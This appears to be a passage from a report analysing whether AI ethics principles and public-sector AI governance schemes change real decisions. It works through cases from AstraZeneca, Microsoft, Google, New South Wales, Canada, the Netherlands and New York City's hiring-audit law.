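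The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. People who agree to be interviewed about ethics are probably more aware of it than their colleagues, and may prefer an explanation that blames their employer. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, practitioners noticed more risks after reading vivid stories of harm, so lack of awareness and lack of power could both be common. The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey, which may help show how common each is.

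Ethics workers at large technology companies and engineers in several other industries describe similar obstacles. The studies of both groups suggest that principles are most likely to be ignored when following them would delay a product or lower a metric that someone's promotion depends on. More detailed principles would help engineers who ask what score to reach, but they wouldn't give anyone the authority to postpone a launch.

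Some ethics workers found ways round this. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This can work when an unfair model also performs badly, such as a speech recogniser that fails on some accents, but it is less likely to work when the unfair version makes more money.

### What changed at AstraZeneca and elsewhere

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it made an unusually thorough attempt to apply its ethics principles. Its board had published the principles in November 2020, and they required the company's use of data and AI to be secure, transparent, fair, accountable and human-centred. AstraZeneca let each part of the business develop its own rules within these principles and started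 four company-wide initiatives.

The company wrote a compliance document that broke each principle down into more concrete statements, and an online playbook on how to develop, test and deploy AI. It set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI, and an internal advisory service to help project teams. Finally, it commissioned an outside firm to audit it in the last three months of 2021, comparing its practices with its published principles.

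AstraZeneca therefore did much more than make an announcement. Project teams now had somewhere to take risky ideas, and the new board could in principle change decisions. The board, the playbook and the compliance document were separate parts of the same programme as the audit, so they can't be counted as its results. The audit also concentrated on processes, and a model can be approved through a sound process and still work badly for some patients.

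Mökander and Floridi list measuring actual outcomes among the main difficulties, along with agreeing common standards across independent divisions and deciding what the audit should cover. AstraZeneca uses AI to sort reports of adverse reactions to its medicines so that staff can deal with severe cases sooner. To measure whether the fairness principle had improved this system, for example, someone would have to check whether reports of severe reactions from some groups of patients waited longer than those from others, before and after the company changed its practices.

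The technology industry offers clearer examples of products that companies changed or dropped. In June 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw features of its Azure Face service that inferred people's emotions, age and gender from their faces. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, presented this as an application of the company's Responsible AI Standard, an internal set of requirements for AI products. She noted that scientists don't agree on what counts as an emotion, and that a system's guesses may not hold across regions and groups of people. Microsoft kept some of the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people.

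Microsoft's withdrawal of its emotion recognition features is good evidence that the company changed a decision, because the product was already on sale and Microsoft gave reasons based on a written standard. It is weaker evidence that the standard caused the change. Critics had attacked emotion recognition for years, and the EU was already negotiating a law that would restrict it, so Microsoft might have withdrawn the features anyway.

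Other decisions of this kind became public only because journalists looked for them. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI in lending decisions, after an internal committee concluded that the system could repeat existing racial and gender biases. Outsiders can't examine a product that was never built, so there are probably more such cases than are publicly known. But companies also have good reason to disclose the projects they turned down more readily than the objections they overruled.

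### Google's revised principles

Google's AI principles are a test of how long such commitments last. The company published them in June 2018, after employee protests over Project Maven. Besides general aims, they listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. The ban on weapons was much more specific than a promise of fairness, so an outsider could often have told whether Google had broken it.

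Google's AI principles appear to have had some effect at first. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The missing certifications alone might have been enough reason to withdraw. The principles had never ruled out all military work, and in 2022 Google was one of four companies to win a place on the replacement contract.

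In February 2025 Google removed the list. In the revised principles, it promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its AI in line with international law and human rights, but no longer names any application it will refuse to build. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, cited global competition over AI as the reason for the revision. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The change resembles what Frimpong calls ethics suppression, since Google still has AI principles and publishes reports on how it applies them.

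A company has less reason to delete a rule that never gets in its way, so Google's removal of the ban is some evidence that the ban had been constraining the company, or that managers expected it to. The evidence is weak because Google may only have wanted to avoid accusations of hypocrisy over work it was going to do anyway. A critic could also conclude that the ban was worth little if Google could remove it as soon as it became inconvenient.

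On either reading, the ban lasted less than seven years, and Google could end it without outside permission. Safety commitments by developers of the most capable models have the same weakness when the developer can rewrite its own commitments. A ban in a law or contract would have been harder to remove because Google would have needed someone else's agreement.

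## Mandatory risk assessment with expert review in New South Wales

The government of New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state, requires its agencies to follow a set of AI ethics principles and to assess their AI systems against them, so agencies can't drop the principles as Google dropped its weapons ban. A committee of experts also reviews the riskier projects. The state's Auditor-General, who independently audits government agencies, has since checked some of the results. There is now fairly good evidence that agencies complete the assessments, but much less that the assessments change the systems.

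### How the scheme works

The first part of the scheme was an ethics policy with five mandatory principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. Agencies have had to consider ethics principles since September 2020, and in March 2022 the government added a compulsory risk assessment. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* notes that the announcement came weeks after the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, found that Revenue NSW had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019. In some cases the agency, which collects the state's taxes and fines, emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people.

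The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022) is a self-assessment questionnaire for agencies. Different officers must take responsibility for the use of the system's output, the project's results, technical performance and data. They rate risks on a five-point scale from very low to very high. A red-light camera is an example of midrange risk, and a system that reviews people's eligibility for benefits without human input is an example of very high risk.

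Some answers should stop a project. For instance, a team that never considered a solution without AI must stop and discuss the project with whoever owns the policy or service. If a team can't answer a question, it should treat the gap as a midrange risk and begin with a pilot. At the end, the officers decide whether to continue as planned, continue with extra safeguards or stop.

In the original version, three kinds of project then had to go to the AI Review Committee: those costing more than A$5 million, those with money from the Digital Restart Fund (a state fund for digital projects), and those where a midrange or higher risk remained after safeguards. The committee can recommend changes but can't order them. An agency that rejects a recommendation should record its reasons, and its own officers remain responsible for the outcome. Those records could show how often the committee's advice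 made a difference, if agencies kept them and someone collected them.

The committee is only partly independent of the agencies it advises. According to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, most members come from universities, research organisations and business, but the government's chief information and digital officer and an assistant police commissioner are also members. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, became its first independent chair in September 2025, as InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* reported.

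The scheme is also linked to project funding. Digital NSW, the government's central technology office, reviews large technology projects for the state treasury. At a parliamentary hearing, Laura Christie, who leads Digital NSW, described this review as the gateway for technology investment (NSW Parliament, 2024). She said adding AI assessment to it would let the government consider AI risks when deciding what to fund.

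The NSW Government combined the two processes in mid-2024 and renamed the AI Assurance Framework the AI Assessment Framework, as its *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology* announced. The new name is arguably more accurate, since agencies largely assess themselves and the committee gives advice. Agencies can still reject that advice, so funding does not strictly depend on following it. However, an agency running a large project may have to explain its refusal to people who influence the project's budget, a pressure that is weaker for smaller projects.

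The 2024 version also narrowed the committee's work. *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* required agencies to refer a project only if a high or very high risk remained after safeguards. An expensive project with midrange risk therefore no longer needed expert review.

### What the Auditor-General found in 2026

The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (August 2026) covered 15 AI projects at 10 agencies. The agencies had assessed 13 of them under the framework and had introduced the other two before it existed. Four of the 15 projects had no cyber risk assessment.

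Agencies had assessed every project in the sample that began under the rules. This looks like high compliance, but the result depends on how the auditors chose the projects. They picked the 10 agencies that used AI the most or had the most to gain from it. Ten of the projects cost less than A$5 million and five cost more, but the report's chapter on AI does not explain how the auditors chose them.

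Selecting systems from agencies' AI registers can overstate how many of their systems the agencies have assessed. All 10 agencies had a register, but four listed only the AI that they had assessed under the framework. If one of those four used 40 AI systems and had assessed 10, its register would contain only those 10. An auditor who picked any three from the register would find an assessment for each, even though the agency had assessed only 25% of its systems.

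If the auditors did use the registers, their sample could not have included unassessed AI at those four agencies. The four agencies' proportional share would be six of the 15 projects. Excluding those six would reduce the result from 13 out of 15 to 7 out of 9, but would still not account for systems missing from the other agencies' registers. The auditors also warned about unapproved AI and about contractors using AI on an agency's behalf.

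Fifteen projects are also a small part of what the government uses. A 2024 Ombudsman survey found more than 275 automated decision-making tools in use or planned, and iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* described that number as probably conservative. Some of these tools may be too simple to count as AI. Even so, the audit is better evidence about well-documented projects than about the government's AI as a whole.

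Only five of the 10 agencies had their own AI policy, although the Auditor-General had recommended a year earlier that agencies write one. Some of the rest were drafting or reviewing a policy, while others relied on the state's ethics policy. The Audit Office of NSW considered relying on the state policy insufficient, because an agency also needs to decide who reviews new uses of AI and how staff should report misuse. Only one agency had considered the particular risks of AI in its purchasing rules.

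The audit is still stronger evidence than Fifth Quadrant's survey, because the auditors looked at specific projects. But they mostly measured activity, counting the assessments without reporting how many led an agency to redesign, delay or abandon a project. They recommended that agencies assess all the AI that the rules cover by 30 June 2027.

### The committee's first dozen projects

One news report suggests that review by the expert committee led to changes in projects. In *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, Brookes reported that the committee passed a dozen high-value or high-risk projects in its first year, all of which needed changes to pass. The projects came from areas such as health and emergency services, and one used facial matching to speed up background checks on people who want to work with children.

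If the committee caused 12 significant design changes in 12 projects, the scheme would be among the most effective in this field. The evidence given to the 2024 parliamentary inquiry is much less specific. Abigail Boyd, a member of the inquiry, asked whether the government had ever turned down a use of AI for failing an ethical test. Christie, who had only recently taken over the framework, could not name a case, but she was sure that some agencies had decided against projects after doing their own assessments.

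Jessica Ho, another official in the department, then described the problems the committee had identified, which included poor data quality, weak data security, compliance with legislation, the use of personal information and the lack of an alternative if the AI did not work. An agency might respond to the lack of an alternative by building a manual process for people the system fails, which would change the service, but it might respond to a question about legislation just by adding a paragraph to a document.

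The officials did not say what kind of change the committee usually asked for, or whether agencies made the changes. The department's later written clarifications, which NSW Parliament also published, dealt mainly with the rules on which projects agencies must refer.

Ho's account makes it plausible that the committee found something to improve in every project. That would be unsurprising, since the projects were large or risky and expert reviewers nearly always have suggestions. But "needed changes to pass" overstates the committee's power, because an agency may legally go ahead without following its advice. The dozen also includes only projects that passed, so it can't show how many others agencies withdrew or never submitted.

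Members of the inquiry repeatedly asked who checks that agencies use the framework properly. Christie replied that her office had chosen to help agencies rather than "mark the homework", and that checking was a job for the Auditor-General and each agency's own audit committee. She argued that assessing every system centrally would create a bottleneck and leave agencies with less expertise of their own. Her concern is reasonable in a government with hundreds of automated tools, but under this arrangement an agency that underrates its own risks may never come to the review committee's attention.

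Boyd gave the example of police facial recognition. She said police officials had told her they had not tested their system for bias, even though US research had found racial bias in related technology. She asked whether the police could have assessed the system themselves and declared it low-risk. Christie could not comment on the case, and the department's written reply suggested asking the police.

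Paul Miller, the Ombudsman, told the same inquiry that clearer standards would make his work easier. If the rules required an independent bias test before any system went into public use, he could respond to a complaint by asking whether the agency had run the test. If it had not, that would itself be maladministration, and he would not have to prove that the algorithm was biased. But such a rule would guarantee only that agencies ran the test, unless it also specified a passing result.

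### Where the seatbelt cameras' safeguards came from

In July 2024 Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, began using AI to detect seatbelt offences. A private company's software scans roadside photographs for people who seem to be breaking seatbelt law. The project was among the first the AI Review Committee reviewed, and the Audit Office of NSW presents it as an example of how the framework can help control risk.

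The project has strong safeguards. Nobody sees most of the photographs, and the operators promptly delete those with no sign of an offence. When the software flags a possible offence, reviewers see only the relevant part of the photograph. At least three people check the case before a driver receives a fine, and a trained Revenue NSW officer makes the final decision.

Much of this probably came from existing law and practice. Transport for NSW built the system on cameras and procedures it already used to catch drivers holding mobile phones, so it knew the legal and privacy issues. It worked out the privacy controls with its lawyers and the state's Privacy Commissioner, then included those controls in the supplier's contract. Parliament passed the necessary changes to the law in 2023. Drivers already had the right to ask for a review of a fine or to go to court.

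The framework also requires agencies to show that a system benefits the community and to consider alternatives to AI. Transport for NSW concluded that police and other staff could not check enough cars by hand, and commissioned modelling from Monash University. The researchers estimated that the cameras would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. But an agency would probably need similar evidence to justify the cost of any large road-safety programme.

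The origin of some other safeguards is unclear, including the number of human reviewers, the public videos explaining the process and the regular audits. The committee may have suggested or strengthened some of them, but in their case study the auditors do not name any that it added. They remark that the framework's principles are also features of good public administration.

### Revenue NSW's vulnerability model

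The Revenue NSW audit concerns a system the agency introduced in September 2018, before any of these rules existed. The agency often recovers debts through garnishee orders, which make a bank or employer hand over a debtor's money. It issued 6,905 in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, according to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*.

To protect vulnerable people from this process, the agency built a machine-learning model to identify them. According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*, the developers compared customers' records with those of 60,000 people the agency already knew to be vulnerable. People may count as vulnerable if, for example, they are homeless or have a mental illness or a serious addiction. If the model flags someone, the agency can remove that person from the queue for a garnishee order.

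The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025) reported that the model's overall accuracy was 83% in April 2025, down from a reported 97% in July 2021. The audit does not explain the fall, and part of it could be due to a difference between the two tests.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the model protects people, because it counts two different errors equally. Vulnerable people the model misses may lose money they need for rent or food, while people it wrongly flags may only avoid enforcement for a while. If 10 in every 100 debtors were vulnerable, a model that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate and protect nobody. The audit gives no separate figure for vulnerable people the model missed.

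The agency regularly tested the model and reported the results to an internal group. But it had never set a minimum level of accuracy, so no result could count as a failure. It also did not compare the model's predictions with its staff's judgements, which might have shown whether people were better at recognising hardship.

Revenue NSW assessed its AI tools against the state's ethics principles in April 2021, but did not reassess them after the framework became compulsory in 2022. This did not break the rules, because reassessing older tools was only a recommendation. Unfamiliarity with the framework is unlikely to explain this, since Revenue NSW is part of the Department of Customer Service, which developed the framework.

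A reassessment might well have revealed that the model had no accuracy target, because the ethics policy calls for explicit performance standards. But the model would have become more accurate only if someone had acted on that finding. The auditors told the department to document its expectations for accuracy and to complete a current risk assessment for every tool by October 2026.

### The 2026 redesign and the new policy

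In early 2026 the government redesigned the framework because it considered the self-assessments too long and too subjective. Agencies now enter their answers in a spreadsheet, which works out the risk level and the safeguards they need. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* reports that an assessment now takes less than 30 minutes instead of days.

More importantly, an agency no longer chooses its own risk rating. Under the old version, a team that wanted to avoid expert review had a reason to rate its risks as low. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* points out that the agency's answers now determine what it must do next, so it can't complete the assessment and then decide that nothing more is needed. But the team still supplies the answers, and could describe a system as less influential than it is.

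The 2022 framework gave a public-facing chatbot as an example of midrange risk, but the new version rates a chatbot that helps people apply for government services as high-risk. Such a chatbot therefore needs a privacy impact assessment, legal and cyber security reviews and accessibility measures, and must go to the committee. Automatic requirements like these could prevent gaps such as the four missing cyber risk assessments that the auditors found.

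The redesign does less for systems already in use. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that agencies would not have to reassess these systems unless their scope, risk or features had changed greatly. A model that becomes less accurate without a design change might not need reassessment, unless the agency treats lower accuracy as a change in risk. The Auditor-General was stricter in August 2026, telling agencies to assess existing systems because the framework applies for as long as a system is in use. Agencies still don't have to follow the committee's advice.

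In July 2026 the government replaced the ethics policy with the NSW AI Operational Policy. Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that agencies must now follow Australia's national AI ethics principles, which brings the state into line with the rest of the country. Each agency must appoint an official accountable for carrying out the policy, and public servants must follow rules on their use of AI.

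The new policy could help agencies that had relied on general principles without deciding who was responsible for applying them. An accountable official will have more influence if they can delay a launch, which may depend on how much authority each agency gives the role. The state's Office for AI told the auditors it would address some of the problems they had found. The Audit Office of NSW plans a separate performance audit of agencies' use of AI. It could then compare the committee's recommendations with the systems agencies later launched.

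## Impact assessments and AI registers in other governments

Canada's federal government has used agencies' answers in impact assessments to set risk levels and duties since 2019, while New South Wales began doing so only in 2026. Several other governments publish registers of the AI they use. Most of the evidence on assessments and registers concerns how many exist, because outsiders can count the documents. The clearest cases of a government dropping an algorithm come from the Netherlands, where the decisions followed an examination of the algorithm itself.

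### How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that replace or assist an official's judgement. Before launching one, a department must complete the Treasury Board of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire about the system's risks and what the department is doing to reduce them. It has about 80 questions, which produce one score for risk and one for risk management, according to *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023). Treasury Board staff set the points for each question based on its importance relative to the others. For example, using personal data adds points (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

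The risk score is a percentage of the maximum and falls into one of four equal bands, from level I (up to 25%) to level IV (above 75%). A department that scores at least 80% of the points for risk management gets a 15% reduction in its risk score.

Suppose the benefits department from the earlier example were Canadian and its fraud model scored 55% for risk, which would put the model at level III. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision and staff must be able to intervene at set points, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). But if the department reported enough safeguards, the discount would lower the model's score to about 47% and move it to level II, where it could make decisions without a human.

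The discount is reasonable if the safeguards work, since a well-tested model is less risky. But the department supplies the answers, so it could avoid a stricter safeguard by describing its existing ones generously. Even at level III, an official could satisfy the rule about human decisions by approving everything the model recommends.

Since 2023 departments have also had to publish the assessment, and the findings of any peer review, before launch. In principle, anyone can therefore check whether a department published on time. The government's open data portal includes assessments of a hiring pilot called Knockri and of tools for processing privately sponsored refugees' applications. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the portal "(and some are)", which suggests that others are missing. Some missing assessments may not have broken the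 rules, because *SCITUS* (2026) gives June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

Cases in which the questionnaire changed a Canadian project are hard to find. A published assessment contains a department's answers but usually not the plan the department had before answering. If departments also published their first drafts, readers could see whether a high score had led them to add human review or remove a source of data.

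### What the registers count

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Comparing the number of published assessments with 409 would be misleading, because many of these systems do things like searching documents and don't help make decisions about people.

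The study classes 86% of the systems as internal. The other 57 or so aren't the right comparison either, because the directive has covered internal services since 2023, and a tool that only civil servants use may still help them decide someone's visa application. Scassa suggested linking the register to the available assessments. If the register also noted which systems the directive covers, anyone could list the missing assessments.

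Das and colleagues also object that the entries cover technical capabilities and efficiency but include little about staff training, uncertain results or how much discretion officials have. From an entry for the benefits department's model, a reader might learn that it ranks claims for investigation, but not whether an investigator can clear a claim that the model scored highly. The researchers studied the register rather than the systems, so their findings concern the quality of the register. The government plans a second version by the end of 2026. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* describes a register that would cover quality assurance, measures of success and steps to reduce bias.

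The British register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, gives public bodies a standard template for explaining how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government introduced it in November 2021, and the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation described the first six records, which came from pilots. By January 2025 there were still only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress that March.

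Publication then sped up. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that the standard became mandatory for central government in 2025 and that there were 125 records by spring 2026, when the article was written. It also reports that the government kept its promise to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March.

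The number of records nearly quadrupled in little more than a year, after three years of slow growth. This is fairly good evidence that pressure gets records published, although the new requirement, the criticism and the deadline came too close together to separate their effects. The promise excluded the public bodies attached to departments and covered only tools that departments had already identified, so a department could overlook a tool and still keep the promise. None of these figures shows whether writing a record led anyone to change the tool.

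Australia's federal government requires agencies to publish a general statement about their use of AI instead of a record for each tool. A year after this became mandatory, researchers found that many statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

The Australian National Audit Office had earlier found a similar gap between using AI and checking it. In its audits of federal bodies' financial statements for 2023–24, it counted 56 bodies that used AI, of which 36 had policies on governing it and 15 had policies on assurance. These figures measure only the uptake of policies, since a body can have an assurance policy without ever having checked a system. The office's 2025 audit of the Australian Taxation Office examined whether checks had been done, and found that most of the models in use had no completed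 data ethics assessment.

### New York City's own tools

New York City requires private employers to commission bias audits of their hiring tools. It asks less of its own agencies, which must report each year any algorithmic tool that helps make decisions with a material effect on the public. Agencies reported 31 tools in 2022, 46 in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 86 in 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

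The growth could reflect more use of AI, fuller reporting or both. Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 39 reported no tools. Some may have none that fit the definition, but the technology office cannot independently verify every submission (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024).

Some entries are detailed. The city's child welfare agency investigates about 50,000 cases a year and uses a model to choose around 3,000 of them for an extra quality review. According to its entry, the agency trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on another 205,241. But the entry omits the test results, so a reader can't learn how often the model misses a child in danger.

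In August 2026 Tom DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, published a follow-up to his 2023 audit of New York City's AI governance. Smart Cities Dive reported that by April the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. It had set up a steering committee and begun developing a process for assessing risks, but it had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

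According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), DiNapoli also found that the city had no complete inventory of its AI and that its risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis". An agency with a doubtful tool can therefore avoid the assessment. The technology office responded by citing the record number of tools disclosed in its latest report, but that count does not show whether the tools were assessed.

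A new city law may assign more responsibility for these checks by creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by late August the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the AI chatbot on the city's MyCity website appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The audit looked at how the chatbot performed, and someone reading only an inventory of the city's AI would probably have missed the problem.

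### What vendors tell public buyers

Governments buy much of their AI, so their assessments often depend on what vendors tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American state and local public bodies, created the AI FactSheet to collect this information. The form asks vendors 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

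Two researchers scored the answers separately on a three-point scale developed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, and then discussed their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score for their answers about training data. One vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images".

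More than half of the forms (21) included no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned some measure of performance but gave no number. Other vendors gave numbers, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. A city considering a chatbot couldn't tell from such a figure whether the test questions resembled those its residents would ask, or whether the chatbot was less accurate in Spanish.

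The interviews suggest several reasons for the vague answers. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. Vendors also worry that competitors could obtain technical details through public records laws. And many build their products on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. A stricter form might make the answers less promotional, but these vendors still couldn't describe the data.

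Some buyers also wanted less detail. One city finance specialist cared about how a product would solve the problem, not how it worked. In other cases, the form helped start a conversation in which officials asked follow-up questions and got better answers. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using it this way, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone.

Vendors now have to complete the form before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. But the coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete, so a vendor can be accepted with an uninformative answer to every question. The researchers worked closely with the coalition, which makes their criticism more credible, but they did not track purchases. The study is therefore good evidence about how the form is completed and checked, but it doesn't show whether any vendor lost a sale because of a weak answer.

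### The Dutch audit and its follow-up

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) examined what AI the Dutch government has and whether anyone has assessed it. The court asked 70 organisations to list all the AI they were using or testing, or had recently abandoned. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems.

The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), reports that 132 of the 287 systems in use or under trial (46%) had a risk assessment. The organisations said that 81 had none and that they did not know whether the other 74 had one. Some of the missing assessments are understandable, because several organisations planned to assess a system only after a trial had shown how it would work. But a third of the systems that organisations themselves rated as high-risk had no assessment.

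Organisations that had assessed a system had mostly looked at privacy. The benefits department's use of earnings records might pass a privacy assessment that doesn't cover whether the model flags too many honest people. The court did not check the organisations' answers or judge the quality of their assessments, so the 46% figure reflects only what they reported.

Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the public register. The 5% makes registration look worse than it was, because 141 of the systems had ended and 167 were still experiments. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those.

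The court also pointed out that organisations have an incentive to underrate the risks of their systems, because the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for those rated high-risk. Organisations rated 155 of the 287 current systems as minimal risk and 30 as high. Of three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints, one rated it minimal risk, one limited and one high. They may have used it for different purposes, which the law treats differently, so the ratings don't prove that anyone was avoiding the rules.

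The register has since grown, from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to a letter the Dutch interior ministry sent to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). It also includes simpler algorithms and those of local governments, so the increase doesn't show how many of the court's 433 systems were added. Departments promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, but the minister decided against making registration a legal duty for now. He asked the government's internal auditors to check whether the register was accurate and complete, which would be more informative than another count.

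### Dutch algorithms that agencies stopped using

Counting all 141 abandoned systems in the court's survey as successes for assessment would greatly exaggerate its effect. Most were experiments, and the reasons organisations gave for ending them included negative advice from the legal department. That would be a decision change, because a check inside the organisation stopped a project. But the court did not report how often this happened, and other trials ended because the model predicted poorly or nobody had time to develop it. Organisations said that 82 of the 141 had performed as well as expected or better.

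The Dutch probation service provides a clearer case. It stopped using algorithms that estimate the risk of reoffending, at least temporarily, after government inspectors found errors in them (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The most serious error, in the inspectors' view, was that the system underestimated the risk.

Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 about one of these algorithms, Oxrec, because it used people's postcodes, but the service was still using it years later. The inspectors may have succeeded because they had more authority, or because a government worries more about an algorithm that underestimates danger than about one that may be unfair to offenders, and this case is not enough to tell which.

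The police also dropped the Crime Anticipation System, an algorithm they had used since 2015 to predict crime levels in each neighbourhood. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry states that they decided to phase it out from December 2025 after one of their regular evaluations. The entry also lists a human rights impact assessment, but doesn't link this to the decision or explain what the evaluation found. The police may have had ethical objections, or the predictions may not have been useful.

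The register did make the decision easier to trace. The police had updated the entry by 12 December. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked the justice minister about a newspaper report that the police had quietly abandoned the system, and the minister replied in March (Van Weel, 2026). If registers kept entries for retired systems and explained why they were retired, researchers could study decisions that otherwise leave little public record.

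Withdrawing an algorithm doesn't necessarily improve the outcome, because something has to replace it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes what happened after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. Its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Judging whether the probation service's decision helped would require comparing the algorithms' errors with those that probation officers make without them.

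## Mandatory bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must hire an outside auditor and publish the results, whereas agencies in New South Wales and Canada largely assess their own systems.

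### What employers have to do

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for employers. They must have an independent auditor test the hiring tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. They must post a summary of the latest audit prominently on their website. They must also tell candidates in the city that they will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Employers that break these rules risk a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

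The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool moves 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women forward, the women's impact ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

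*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact on a group, so a ratio of 0.67 would attract attention. But this benchmark is only a rule of thumb. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio by showing that the tool measures what the job requires, and a higher ratio doesn't guarantee that the tool is lawful.

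Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool unchanged, but it breaks the law if it doesn't publish the audit results, even if the ratio is 0.95. Any pressure to improve the tool has to come from people who read the audit. Applicants might avoid the employer, lawyers might sue it, or the employer might ask its vendor for a fairer product.

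### Few published audits, and "null compliance"

*Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports a search for the audits a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

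The students may have missed some notices, because employers can send them directly to applicants and the students did not apply for jobs. But the share of employers with an audit report, 5%, may be higher than the share among employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had published an audit.

These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell whether the law covers an employer with no report. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". The employer may not use a hiring tool, may not have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or it may have paid for an audit and hidden the result.

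Employers have this freedom because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people.

Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties. If one gave a résumé score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and references 30% each, the law would require a bias audit. If the other gave the score 30%, interviews 40% and references 30%, it would need no audit as long as it never used the score to overrule its other conclusions.

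The definition was controversial before the law took effect. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Campaign groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers in their sample, 26 replied and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but each employer decides this for itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

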